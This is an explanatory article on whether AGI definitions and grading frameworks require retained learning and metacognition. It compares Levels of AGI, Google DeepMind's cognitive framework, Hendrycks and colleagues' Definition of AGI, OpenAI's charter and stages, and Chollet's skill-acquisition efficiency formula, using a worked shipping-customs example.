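# Metacognition and retained learning as criteria for artificial general intelligence

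## What "general" means and what the two criteria add

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Researchers have used the term since 1997 and still dispute its exact definition. Nearly all agree that breadth, the range of tasks a system can already do, matters. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. They disagree about whether breadth is enough. Some definitions, and several recent schemes for grading AI systems, add two criteria. The first is retained learning, the ability to learn a new skill and still have it later. The second is metacognition, which is knowledge of one's own cognitive processes and the ability to monitor and control them.

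Suppose a shipping firm can buy one of two systems. The first does a thousand office tasks, all of which it was trained on. The second does six hundred. Then the government introduces a customs tariff that neither system was trained on. The second system works through the official guidance, gets some declarations wrong, improves with correction, and still files them properly a month later. It also flags the shipments it will probably misclassify and leaves them for a clerk. The first system fills in the new forms as fluently as any others, but after a month of corrections it still makes the same mistakes as on the first day.

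Which system is more general depends on whether one counts the tasks each can do on the day of purchase or some years later. On the day of purchase, the first can do four hundred more. Whether the second catches up depends on how fast it learns and how much it retains. At one new task a month it needs 33 years, and at one a day about thirteen months. If it loses an old task each time it learns a new one, it never catches up, however fast it learns. Metacognition doesn't directly add to either count, but it affects how far the firm can rely on it. If the second system's flags are reliable, the clerk can leave its unflagged declarations alone, but has to check every one of the first system's.

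Some researchers judge generality only by how many tasks a system can do when it is tested. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of that year were already AGIs. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) summarises their case as resting on the range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input that the models could handle, and on the models' ability to "learn" from a few examples. The quotation marks are Morris and colleagues' own, and whether they are warranted depends on how a language model works.

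### When a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has many billions of weights, and training sets their values. The developers' software gives the network a stretch of text, and the network outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. If the network gave probability p to the word or fragment that actually came next, the penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The software then works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the penalty, and moves the weight a very small step that way. After enough repetitions, the weights encode grammar, many facts and many skills. Later stages of training adjust the same weights further, using worked examples of good answers and tasks that a grader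 scores.

After training, developers usually leave the weights fixed while people use the model, partly because changing them takes much more computation than producing an answer. A single copy of the weights also typically serves a very large number of users, so a change made for one customer would reach all the others. Developers test a particular set of weights before release, and those tests stop being informative once the weights change. The reason that matters most here is that many skills depend on the same weights, so adjusting them for a new task can damage old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers do retrain models and release new versions, and a customer can sometimes pay for a version trained further on the customer's own data. But correcting a model during ordinary use normally doesn't change its weights.

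A correction changes the context window, which is the text and other input that a model can take into account at one time. The shipping firm can paste in the new tariff guidance and five correctly completed declarations, and the model may well complete a sixth correctly. This is called in-context learning, and it often works impressively, but it lasts only as long as the material stays in the window. In a new session with an empty window, the model performs as it did before the correction.

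Developers can get round this with external memory, such as notes, files or databases that a system writes and later reads back into its context window. To do this, the model needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. With a decent harness, a system with fixed weights could write down what it worked out about the tariff, find the note a month later, and file the declarations as if it had remembered. From the outside, it might look just like the second system in the example. People disagree about whether such notes give the system a memory or only something to look up.

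*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), states in a footnote that many current systems learn only during training or in context. It adds that robust and adaptive behaviour also requires learning new things over time and retaining them.

### Acquisition, retention and metacognition

Retained learning consists of two abilities, and a system can have one without the other. Skill acquisition is learning to do a task the system could not do before, through instruction, examples or practice. Retention means that what was learned can still be used after a delay, in a new session, and after the system has learned other things. Burnell and colleagues make the same distinction, using the terms "learning" and "memory". In their examples, a system that recalls its old facts perfectly but can't update them has a learning problem, while one that took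 in the new facts and has since lost them has a memory problem.

They concede that acquisition and retention may be hard to separate in testing. One approach is to test twice, right after the lesson and again later in a new session. Failing the first test suggests a problem with acquisition. Passing the first but failing the second suggests a problem with retention, which is the expected result for a model with fixed weights and no external memory.

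Retention also involves several kinds of memory. Burnell and colleagues list separate forms for general facts, particular events, skills and planned actions. In people, one form can be impaired while another still works. A 1980 study they cite, by Neal Cohen and Larry Squire, found that people with amnesia could learn and keep a pattern-analysing skill. Burnell and colleagues also count forgetting, the removal of outdated, wrong or irrelevant information, as a separate ability. For example, a customs system would be worse off if it kept last year's rates alongside this year's and had no way to tell them apart. Researchers use the term continual learning for acquiring knowledge and skills one after another while keeping the earlier ones.

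The idea of metacognition comes from developmental psychology. In *Metacognition and cognitive monitoring* (1979), John Flavell wrote about young children, who know rather little about their own thinking and do little to check their memory or comprehension. He described metacognitive knowledge as stored beliefs about oneself and others as thinkers, about tasks and strategies, and about how these affect the outcome. He distinguished this from metacognitive experiences, which occur during a task and often concern how well it is going. For example, a student's belief that she is bad at dates is metacognitive knowledge, while her sudden sense during a history exam that an answer looks wrong is a metacognitive experience.

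Nelson and Narens (1990) divided cognitive processes into an object level, where remembering or problem-solving happens, and a meta-level above it, a structure that later work adopted. Monitoring informs the meta-level of how the work is going, and control lets the meta-level change what the object level does. The meta-level also holds a model of the object level and sends new commands based on the feedback, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry explains.

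Burnell and colleagues combine the two traditions into a three-part division. Metacognitive knowledge is a system's standing knowledge of its own abilities, limits and habits, which they note could be considered another kind of world knowledge. Metacognitive monitoring is judging one's own cognition as it happens: how likely an answer is to be right, how well one is learning something, whether a mistake has just occurred, and where a piece of information came from. Metacognitive control is acting on those judgments, for instance by correcting an error or changing how one studies.

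The division matters because monitoring and control can fail separately. A customs system with good monitoring but no control might correctly estimate that it has a 30% chance of classifying a shipment properly, then submit the declaration anyway. Another might refer one declaration in ten to a clerk but choose them more or less at random, so that monitoring doesn't guide its control. Monitoring can also be systematically wrong. In people, answers that come to mind easily are often right, but according to the encyclopedia entry, the same ease creates an illusion of correctness in hurried reasoning. The question also comes up for AI because chatbots can give fluent but mistaken answers, although a text's fluency is weak evidence of what, if anything, the system registered about its own reliability.

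The two criteria interact when a learner decides what to study next. Burnell and colleagues give the example of dropping material one already knows well to work on material one doesn't. A system that can't judge how much it has learned will waste practice on the wrong things or stop too soon. It may still learn, but probably more slowly, and the speed of learning made a large difference in the calculation for the two office systems.

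### The criteria in early definitions of AGI

These requirements are older than language models. The first known use of the term AGI comes from Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper mostly about arms races. Gubrud meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and to stand in for human intelligence in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. (Burnell and colleagues quote the definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound rather more peaceable than it was.)

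The first verb in Gubrud's definition covers acquisition. The definition doesn't mention metacognition, and Gubrud more or less dismisses it, saying that such systems need not be conscious or have any other competence "not strictly relevant to their application". A system running a mine would need to notice its own errors only if the work required it. The definition doesn't mention retention either, but Gubrud plainly took it for granted. A few lines later he points out that such a machine could be "copied without a 20-year educational process", which is an advantage only if the machine still has what it learned when someone copies it.

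Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, came up with the same term in 2001 as a title for a book that Ben Goertzel was planning. In the preface to that book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) describe AGI, "loosely speaking", as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, which can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve new ones unknown to them at their creation. This is much closer to the two criteria. Self-understanding and self-control correspond fairly well to metacognitive knowledge and control. The clause about new problems describes acquisition and excludes a system whose makers trained it on everything in advance. In a later chapter, the two editors also require a system to improve itself from observations of its own performance. Again there is no separate clause for retention, though a system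 would hardly have improved if it did not retain the change.

Another chapter in the same book comes close to making retention an explicit requirement. In it, Peter Voss, who was developing an AGI prototype at Adaptive A.I., held that the mark of general intelligence is the ability to acquire and improve knowledge and skills, regardless of how much a system already has. He required learning to be "cumulative", with new knowledge connected to existing knowledge. The system he described also monitors and controls its own settings, such as its learning rate. Voss complained that many AI systems did all their learning in one batch and could not adapt further without retraining. This is a fair description of systems with fixed weights, though he wrote it well before language models made them familiar. He also acknowledged that generality can weaken performance on a single task. If the chess computer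 Deep Blue had also been designed to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness, he wrote, it would not have beaten a world champion, all else being equal.

Voss, Goertzel and Pennachin were all building systems of the kind they described, so their definitions also served as design goals. Goertzel and Pennachin admitted that none of the approaches in the book had been very successful yet. The definitions are good evidence of what the people who popularised the term meant by it, but weaker evidence that a system must have these abilities to be general, since nobody had a broadly capable system that lacked them for comparison.

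Later definitions kept the emphasis on new tasks and mostly dropped the self-understanding. Wang and Goertzel, in their *Introduction* to a 2012 volume on the foundations of the field, described general-purpose capability that includes generalising to fundamentally new areas. Murray Shanahan, in the 2015 book *The Technological Singularity*, defined AGI as AI that is not specialised for particular jobs and "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". This definition measures breadth by the tasks a system can learn rather than those it can already do. Morris and colleagues, whose "Levels of AGI" scheme builds on this definition among others, class learning as a metacognitive capability. That conflates learning a task with judging how well one has learned it, which the division set out above treats as separate abilities. Shanahan's definition covers only the first.

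Shanahan's definition also doesn't mention retention, probably because nobody had much reason to mention it. In ordinary English, saying that someone learned to drive last year implies that they can still drive today. In-context learning broke that connection by producing systems that can pick up a task in minutes and lose it when the session ends. A model with fixed weights and no external memory could, hypothetically, pick up any human task from instructions in its context window but have to start from nothing in each new session. Shanahan's definition would include this model if read literally, but not if "learn" has its usual meaning.

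## What the AGI grading frameworks require

A definition like Shanahan's only separates AGI from everything else. A grading framework has to measure how far a system has progressed toward AGI, so it must specify which abilities count, whom to compare the system with, and how failing some of the tests affects its grade. The main frameworks treat retained learning and metacognition quite differently, and the best-known one leaves open whether a system needs either to get a grade.

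### A grid of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first version of "Levels of AGI" in 2023 and revised it in September 2025. They agreed with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that breadth is crucial, but argued that it is not enough. In their view, a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, does not yet perform well enough for its breadth to count. They therefore grade systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

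The grid by Morris and colleagues has a row for each level of performance and separate columns for Narrow and General systems. Level 0 covers calculators and other things that involve no AI. An Emerging system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and an Exceptional system the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everybody. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but Narrow. The General column contains only four AI systems, the 2023 versions of ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, all in the Emerging row. Morris and colleagues think the Competent row of that column, which they mark as not yet achieved, best matches what most earlier writers, including Legg and Shanahan, meant by AGI. The 2025 revision kept this assessment, but the passage explaining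 it still describes the models of September 2023, so the assessment is poor evidence about later models.

The percentiles compare a system with adults who already have the relevant skill. For writing English, for example, the comparison group includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. This works well for most tasks but rather badly for learning. If the task is to learn customs classification, the "skilled adults" could be people who already classify shipments for a living, in which case the comparison measures how good the system becomes. They could also be capable beginners, in which case it measures how fast the system improves. A system might beat most beginners but very few professionals, and Morris and colleagues don't say which group they would use.

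Morris and colleagues list six principles that they think any definition of AGI should meet, one of which is to focus on cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones. They think physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. But they call metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites for systems to achieve generality", and give as examples the ability to learn new tasks and the ability to know when to ask a person for clarification or help. The heading of the General column also mentions these abilities, describing a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills".

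"Levels of AGI" does not provide a benchmark, describing the work of building one as immensely complex and requiring people from many organisations and disciplines. It does suggest what a benchmark should include, such as tests of three metacognitive abilities: learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and social abilities such as theory of mind (working out what other people believe, want or intend).

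Their reason for including skill learning is that nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. This is a good argument about generality, and the shipping firm is a similar case, since its customs tariff rules change after training has finished. They include knowing when to ask for help because it supports alignment (roughly, getting AI systems to do what people intend) and appropriate interaction with people, and theory of mind because an aligned system has to model its users accurately. Both claims may well be true, but they are reasons for wanting a system to be safe and useful, and a system could presumably be general without being either.

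The missing argument could be that a system that can't tell when a task is beyond its ability will do some tasks well and others badly without warning, so people can safely give it only some of the tasks it can do. Morris and colleagues come close to this argument when they discuss autonomy, which they grade on a separate scale that runs from a person doing everything to a fully autonomous AI agent. They suggest that the upper three levels may only work well if a system is strong on certain metacognitive abilities, such as learning when to ask a human for help. But the autonomy scale concerns how people choose to use a system and doesn't change the system's place in the grid.

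### Three gaps in the grid

Morris and colleagues classify learning as part of metacognition, as their reading of Shanahan's definition showed. They have some basis for this, because learning new skills requires, as they point out, related abilities such as choosing a suitable learning strategy, which is metacognitive. But a system can also pick up a skill from five worked examples without choosing a strategy. If one label covers both abilities, the shipping firm could not tell from a report that a system does "fairly well on metacognitive tasks" whether it learns fast but has no idea of its own limits, or knows its limits exactly but never gets past them.

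The proposed tests don't measure retention. None of the three metacognitive tasks includes a delay, a new session or intervening learning, so a model could pass the skill-learning task entirely within its context window and retain nothing the next day. A tester couldn't object that in-context learning is the wrong kind of learning, because another of the six principles is to judge what a system can do, not how it does it. Under that principle, the only way to detect forgetting is to test the system again later. Morris and colleagues don't ask for a delayed test, but they do want testers to keep adding tasks to the benchmark, so somebody could add one.

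Morris and colleagues also don't make clear what "prerequisite" means in practice. To explain why the 2023 chatbots belong in the Emerging row, they mention short essays and simple coding, at which the chatbots were already Competent, and mathematics and factual accuracy, at which they were not. They don't mention learning, asking for help or theory of mind. Perhaps they thought that in-context learning was enough to match an unskilled person, which is all that the Emerging row requires. That view is defensible, but they never state it. Later they ask whether a system must always perform some tasks, "such as metacognitive tasks", to count as general at a given level, but leave the question open.

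They also describe the pass mark in three inconsistent ways. First, a system that passes the majority of the benchmark at a given level can be treated, for practical purposes, as having reached that level. Second, the required share will probably be "a very high percentage" but not 100%. Third, identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at that level.

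Suppose the benchmark has a hundred tasks, three of them metacognitive. If the pass mark is a bare majority, a system can fail all three and 46 others. If it is 90%, which Morris and colleagues mention only as an example, the system can still fail all three and seven others. Only the last formulation would exclude such a system, since people can typically learn a procedure at work and remember it the next week. Morris and colleagues tolerate some failures because individual people are uneven too and still count as generally intelligent. That seems right for a task like sketching or mental arithmetic, but it fits poorly with calling an ability a prerequisite, which normally means that nothing else can make up for its absence.

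### Separate faculties for learning, memory and metacognition

Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both the 2023 grid and the cognitive framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026. The newer framework closes the first of these gaps and partly closes the other two. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the others. Theory of mind has moved from metacognition to social cognition.

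Learning is now a separate faculty with six kinds: forming concepts, associating things that occur together, learning from rewards and punishments, learning by watching others, learning a skill through practice, and learning languages, including programming languages. Metacognition is also a faculty, and Burnell and colleagues divide it into the knowledge, monitoring and control described earlier. Oddly, asking for help is no longer a named ability, and the abilities listed under metacognitive control are correcting errors and choosing learning strategies. Their general definition covers any use of self-knowledge to adjust one's thinking or strategy, so it could probably include asking a clerk or declining to answer, but a test designer who worked only from the list of abilities would not think to test for either.

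The requirement for retention is less specific. A footnote to the definition of learning says that AI systems should learn and retain new knowledge and skills over time, but it doesn't set a test. Retention would be measured as part of the memory faculty. Burnell and colleagues suggest judging memory by how much a system can remember, for how long, and how accurately, but they don't set a minimum delay.

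Memory poses a further problem as a faculty. Burnell and colleagues say that evaluating it typically involves testing both the knowledge a system already has and its ability to store and retrieve new information. A language model with fixed weights may do very well on the first and fail the second completely. Their taxonomy lists eight kinds of specialist knowledge and five kinds of common sense under memory. They note that the simplest way to score a faculty is to aggregate the results of every task in it. If most of those tasks test existing knowledge, a system that retains nothing new could still get a good memory score. They think a more sophisticated statistical model might be better, but it wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Testers could avoid it by reporting results for existing and new knowledge separately, which the framework allows but doesn't require.

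The evaluation has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a broad set of tasks covering each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability, and the tasks should vary in difficulty and format. Testers should ideally keep the tasks private, because a system whose training data included the questions or their solutions may only be repeating them. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.

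Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including instructions and access to tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. Levels of AGI instead uses skilled adults for comparison, which can give very different results. Someone who knows more law than 60% of adults with a school-leaving certificate may know less than almost any lawyer. For learning, however, the newer comparison with a representative sample makes more sense, because most of those people would be beginners at a new task, just like the system.

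Finally, testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten scores are kept separate, as a cognitive profile, rather than combined into a single total. Burnell and colleagues want each score to come with an estimate of its uncertainty, because AI systems can give very different results when they repeat the same task and because a test may not isolate the faculty it is meant to measure. Isolating the faculty is especially difficult for metacognition. A system that rarely makes mistakes has few chances to notice one, so its score for catching errors may reflect its general competence as much as its self-monitoring.

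Burnell and colleagues describe three possible results, but they set no threshold on the profile above which a system counts as AGI. A system below the human median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many such situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

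Under the ten-faculty framework, however, a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. This requirement is firmer than anything in Levels of AGI, and it applies to learning, memory and metacognition alike. It is also close to being true by definition, because the ten faculties are meant to cover human cognition. According to the framework, it still takes empirical study to find out whether a weakness in one of them matters for practical work.

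### A contest for the missing tests

In March 2026 nobody could have carried out this evaluation in full, because many of the tests didn't exist. Burnell and colleagues judged that useful benchmarks existed for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but that there were large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks were also completely public, so models had probably been trained on them.

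Google therefore launched a contest alongside the framework on Kaggle, its site for data-science competitions. Burnell and colleagues announced that entrants had from 17 March to 16 April to design evaluations for one of five faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. Entrants could test their designs on a selection of leading models through Kaggle's benchmark platform. The $200,000 in prizes consisted of $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each faculty's track and four grand prizes of $25,000 for the best entries overall.

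One entrant, writing in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), explained the premise that existing general benchmarks make it hard to know whether a model is solving a new problem or matching it to something in its training data. The entrant's benchmark, for the executive functions track, asked models to schedule employees' shifts. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 100 according to how close it comes to the best possible schedule, which a conventional optimisation program can compute. A generator produces new problems of any size, from 105 to 3,360 slots. The average score across all the models fell from 81.5 on the small problems to 28.6 on the large ones, which is more informative than a single pass or fail.

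Generating new problems on demand also helps reconcile open-source release with private test sets. In a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Kang described open-source results as part of what such hackathons are meant to produce. Openness helps other researchers but conflicts somewhat with keeping test sets private. With a generator, people can read the code without learning which problems a model will face. This seems harder to do with, for example, a fixed set of questions about a model's own limitations.

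Memory was not among the contest's five tracks. The organisers chose the faculties where they thought the gap in testing was largest, and memory probably looked well covered because tests of world knowledge count towards it. But those tests measure what a model knew before the test began. Entrants could have covered retention by adding a second test after a delay in the learning track, or by asking models in the metacognition track to predict what they would still remember. The contest offered money for tests of acquisition and metacognition, but neither track required entrants to test retention.

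### Memory storage as a tenth of the score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest treatment of retention. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by giving people many different mental tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. Three of them cover memory: working memory, the storage of long-term memories and their retrieval. The other seven are speed, mathematics, general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, reading and writing, and the processing of images and of sound.

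Long-term memory storage is the ability to acquire new information from recent experience and keep it. Its 10% is split into 4% for linking unrelated things, such as faces and names, 3% for remembering the gist of stories, films and past events, and 3% for exact recall of things like phone numbers and diagrams. Every test must take place in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off. The delay is usually 48 hours' or a week's "worth of experiences", so the system has to deal with other material in between. This is very close to retention as defined earlier.

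Most of these tests, however, are about facts and events. Only one of the ten percentage points is specifically for retaining a procedure. In one example, the tester teaches the system an invented cipher and, 48 hours later, asks it to encrypt a message using the cipher's name. In another, the system learns steps for cleaning a type of dataset and must apply them a week later. Another point is for remembering a user's preferences and corrections without a reminder, such as always using the Oxford comma. This is close to what the shipping firm wanted from its second system. A system that remembered everything about the firm's staff could earn the other eight points without getting any better at customs forms.

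Acquisition has no domain of its own. The nearest item is "adaptation", worth 1%, which uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, is told only whether each choice was right, and must notice when the rule changes without warning. A system passes with fewer than 15 errors. This involves learning from feedback, but only of a simple rule over a few minutes. The memory tests also depend on acquisition, since a system can't recall a cipher it never learned. But because there is no test straight after the lesson, a score of zero doesn't show whether the system failed to learn the cipher or learned it and then forgot it.

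Metacognition has no domain either, most likely because the domains come from a theory built on the results of conventional intelligence tests. People taking these tests mostly answer questions and seldom estimate how likely their answers are to be right, so the results would have been unlikely to reveal a separate metacognitive ability.

The item in the framework closest to metacognition covers hallucinations, or confident false statements. It is worth 4% and belongs to long-term memory retrieval. One example asks for the key strategy behind Napoleon's South African campaign, and the right response is that he never fought one. To pass, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, without using any tools.

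A system could pass this by recognising which questions it can't answer and declining them, which takes both metacognitive monitoring and control. It could also pass by knowing nearly all the answers, which takes neither, or, if the rate counts only wrong answers, by replying "I don't know" to everything. So the item is a useful measure of whether people can trust what a system tells them, but only an indirect measure of metacognition. Hendrycks and colleagues include a few other items that touch on metacognition. In some of the memory tests, the system has to say whether it has seen a face before, and one question about *Star Wars* is about Darth Vader's midi-chlorian count, for which the correct answer is that the film doesn't discuss it. But no item requires a system to estimate its chance of being right, predict how well it will do, or decide when it needs help. Theory of mind, which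 Morris and colleagues placed under metacognition and Burnell and colleagues under social cognition, comes under reasoning here and is worth 2%.

Hendrycks and colleagues count only a score of 100% as AGI. Taken strictly, this makes every item compulsory, so a system that can't store new memories is not an AGI, however well it does elsewhere. But they also report the total as a percentage, and warn that a system could reach 90% while scoring zero on memory storage, a deficit they compare to amnesia.

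### OpenAI's charter and five stages

The AGI definition with the most commercial backing comes from the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which includes neither metacognition nor retained learning. Morris and colleagues like its focus on what systems can do and think it corresponds best to their Exceptional level, but they object that some tasks that take intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value.

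Whether the charter implies retained learning depends on which work it covers. If it covers only the work people do at the time of testing, a system could qualify by having trained on all of it, like the shipping firm's first system on a much larger scale. If it also covers the work they will do three years later, the system must either learn on the job or rely on its developers to keep retraining it. The charter doesn't specify which, but in most jobs an employee who learned nothing after the first day would not outperform colleagues for long.

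The case for requiring metacognition is weaker. A system can outperform people by being right more often, without knowing when it is wrong. The phrase in OpenAI's definition that best supports the requirement is "highly autonomous". Morris and colleagues hold that a fully autonomous AI would know when to consult a human, but they are describing their own autonomy scale, and OpenAI's wording doesn't commit the company to the same view. OpenAI's shorter description of AGI, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is too brief to settle the question.

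In July 2024 OpenAI also gave its staff a five-stage scale, which Bloomberg obtained and other outlets reported. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages as Chatbots, which can hold a conversation; Reasoners, with human-level problem-solving; Agents, which can take actions; Innovators, which can aid in invention; and Organizations, which can do the work of an organisation. PYMNTS, also drawing on Bloomberg, reported that a Reasoner solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate and that an Agent can spend several days acting on a user's behalf.

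None of these descriptions mentions learning, memory or knowing one's limits. The Agents stage seems to require some retention, since a system can't usefully work for several days if it forgets what it agreed to the day before. But an agent could keep track of a job with a long context window or a file of notes, without getting any better at the work. The Organizations stage is a stronger case for retained learning. A firm that never learned from its mistakes or adapted to a new tariff would eventually go out of business, so a system that did all of a firm's work would presumably need to acquire skills and keep them. OpenAI didn't state this requirement, which is inferred from what organizations do.

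The scale also leaves unclear when a system becomes an AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale, given that the company exists to build it. Axios doubted that the scale was more precise than the term it was meant to clarify, since "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to define as AGI. New principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 focus more on the present and less on a future AGI than the company's charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

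### The frameworks side by side

In the table below, "required" means that a system without the ability falls short of AGI or of human generality under the framework. "Scored" means that the ability has its own test or score, even if some of the tests don't exist yet. "Implied" means that the framework doesn't name the ability, but either is hard to satisfy without it or covers it only through a related item. The entries for OpenAI are the most open to argument because its definitions are short.

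| Framework | Skill acquisition | Retention | Metacognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues | Required in principle, but not scored | Implied by "learning new skills" | Required in principle, but not scored |
| Cognitive framework, by Burnell and colleagues | Required and scored | Required, but scored together with older knowledge | Required and scored |
| A Definition of AGI, by Hendrycks and colleagues | Required, but scored separately only as adaptation (1%) | Required and scored (10%) | Implied by the hallucination item (4%) |
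| OpenAI's charter | Implied, if "work" includes future work | Implied, if "work" includes future work | Absent |
| OpenAI's five stages | Implied at the Organizations stage | Implied from the Agents stage upwards | Absent |

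## Acquiring a new skill: definitions and tests

A framework that requires skill acquisition needs a test that can distinguish learning a new skill from having been prepared for it. The shipping firm's first system fills in every form that its makers trained it on, but its results on those forms can't be used to predict how well it would handle a new one. The best-known attempt at such a test came from a paper that redefined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

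### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like without making it any more intelligent. They can add training data or write their own solution into the program. If an engineer works out how to solve a type of IQ question and turns the method into code, the program's correct answers show only that the engineer is intelligent.

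Chollet described what amounts to a lookup table for a video game to show how far data alone can go. The table stores a huge number of situations, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and plays its move. If the stored situations cover the game densely enough, the program will play well, and more data will make it play better. But it will never get better at handling situations unlike those in the table, because that depends only on how it measures similarity.

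Chollet thought the celebrated game-playing systems of the time were not so different. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet accepts that adding data is a fair strategy for anyone who only wants skill at a particular task, and that may be all the shipping firm wants on the day of purchase. But a high score can come from quick learning or from long preparation, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

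### Chollet's formula for intelligence

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, taking three things into account. Priors are the relevant information that a system already has when it starts on a task. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the training examples. Each task contributes, roughly, skill times generalisation difficulty, divided by priors plus experience. In full:

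$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

Avg is the average over all tasks T in the chosen range. θ_T is the skill level that counts as good enough, and ω_T is the value the tester places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback a system goes through in training, and P_C is the probability of that curriculum. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a system that learns the task only some of the time gets a lower total.

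The other three terms depend on algorithmic complexity. H(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when y is available as input. Sol is the shortest program that does the task well enough, TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and IS₀ is the system before training. Then:

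$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol, IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

$$P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

$$E = \frac{1}{H(Sol)} \sum_t \left[ H(Sol \mid IS_t) - H(Sol \mid IS_t, data_t) \right]$$

The generalisation difficulty (GD) of a task is the fraction of its solution still missing once one has the untrained system and the simplest program that fits the training examples. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. Suppose the training examples label −0.75 as false and 0.15 as true. A very short program, "true if above zero", fits both but mislabels a test point at −0.1, whose correct label is true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. A task has zero GD if the simplest program that fits the training examples also passes the test.

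P, the priors term, is the fraction of the solution that the system already contains. Knowledge irrelevant to the task adds almost nothing to P, so a system isn't penalised much for knowing a lot of history when the task is customs classification.

E, the experience term, is the sum over all training steps of the relevant information that is new to the system. Chollet compares a fast learner that needs ten steps to learn a lesson with a slow one that needs a hundred. If both go through all hundred steps, every step counts toward the slow learner's experience, but only the first ten count toward the fast learner's, because the other ninety contain nothing new to it.

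Suppose the shortest adequate program for classifying goods under the new customs tariff is 1,000 bits long. Two systems each start with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2. Each correctly completed declaration offers 30 bits of information that the learner lacks. The fast learner absorbs all of it and needs ten declarations, so E is 10 × 30 / 1,000, or 0.3. The slow learner absorbs only a quarter of what each declaration offers and needs forty, so E is 1.2. (It can exceed 1 because information that a system fails to absorb counts again the next time.) Both end up classifying 90% of goods correctly, and GD is 0.5 for both. A third system, which its developers trained on the tariff in advance, already has 950 of the 1,000 bits and needs no declarations at all. Its GD can be at most 0.05, because only 50 bits are missing. With the task's value set at 1, the contributions are:

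| System | Final skill | GD | P | E | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Slow learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| Trained in advance | 0.9 | 0.05 or less | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 or less |

All three would tie on an ordinary benchmark. By Chollet's measure, the fast learner scores nearly three times as high as the slow one and at least eighteen times as high as the system trained in advance. The last result follows from the definition, because a system that already knows the answer has no chance to show that it can learn, but it seems strange if one thinks of intelligence as what a system can do.

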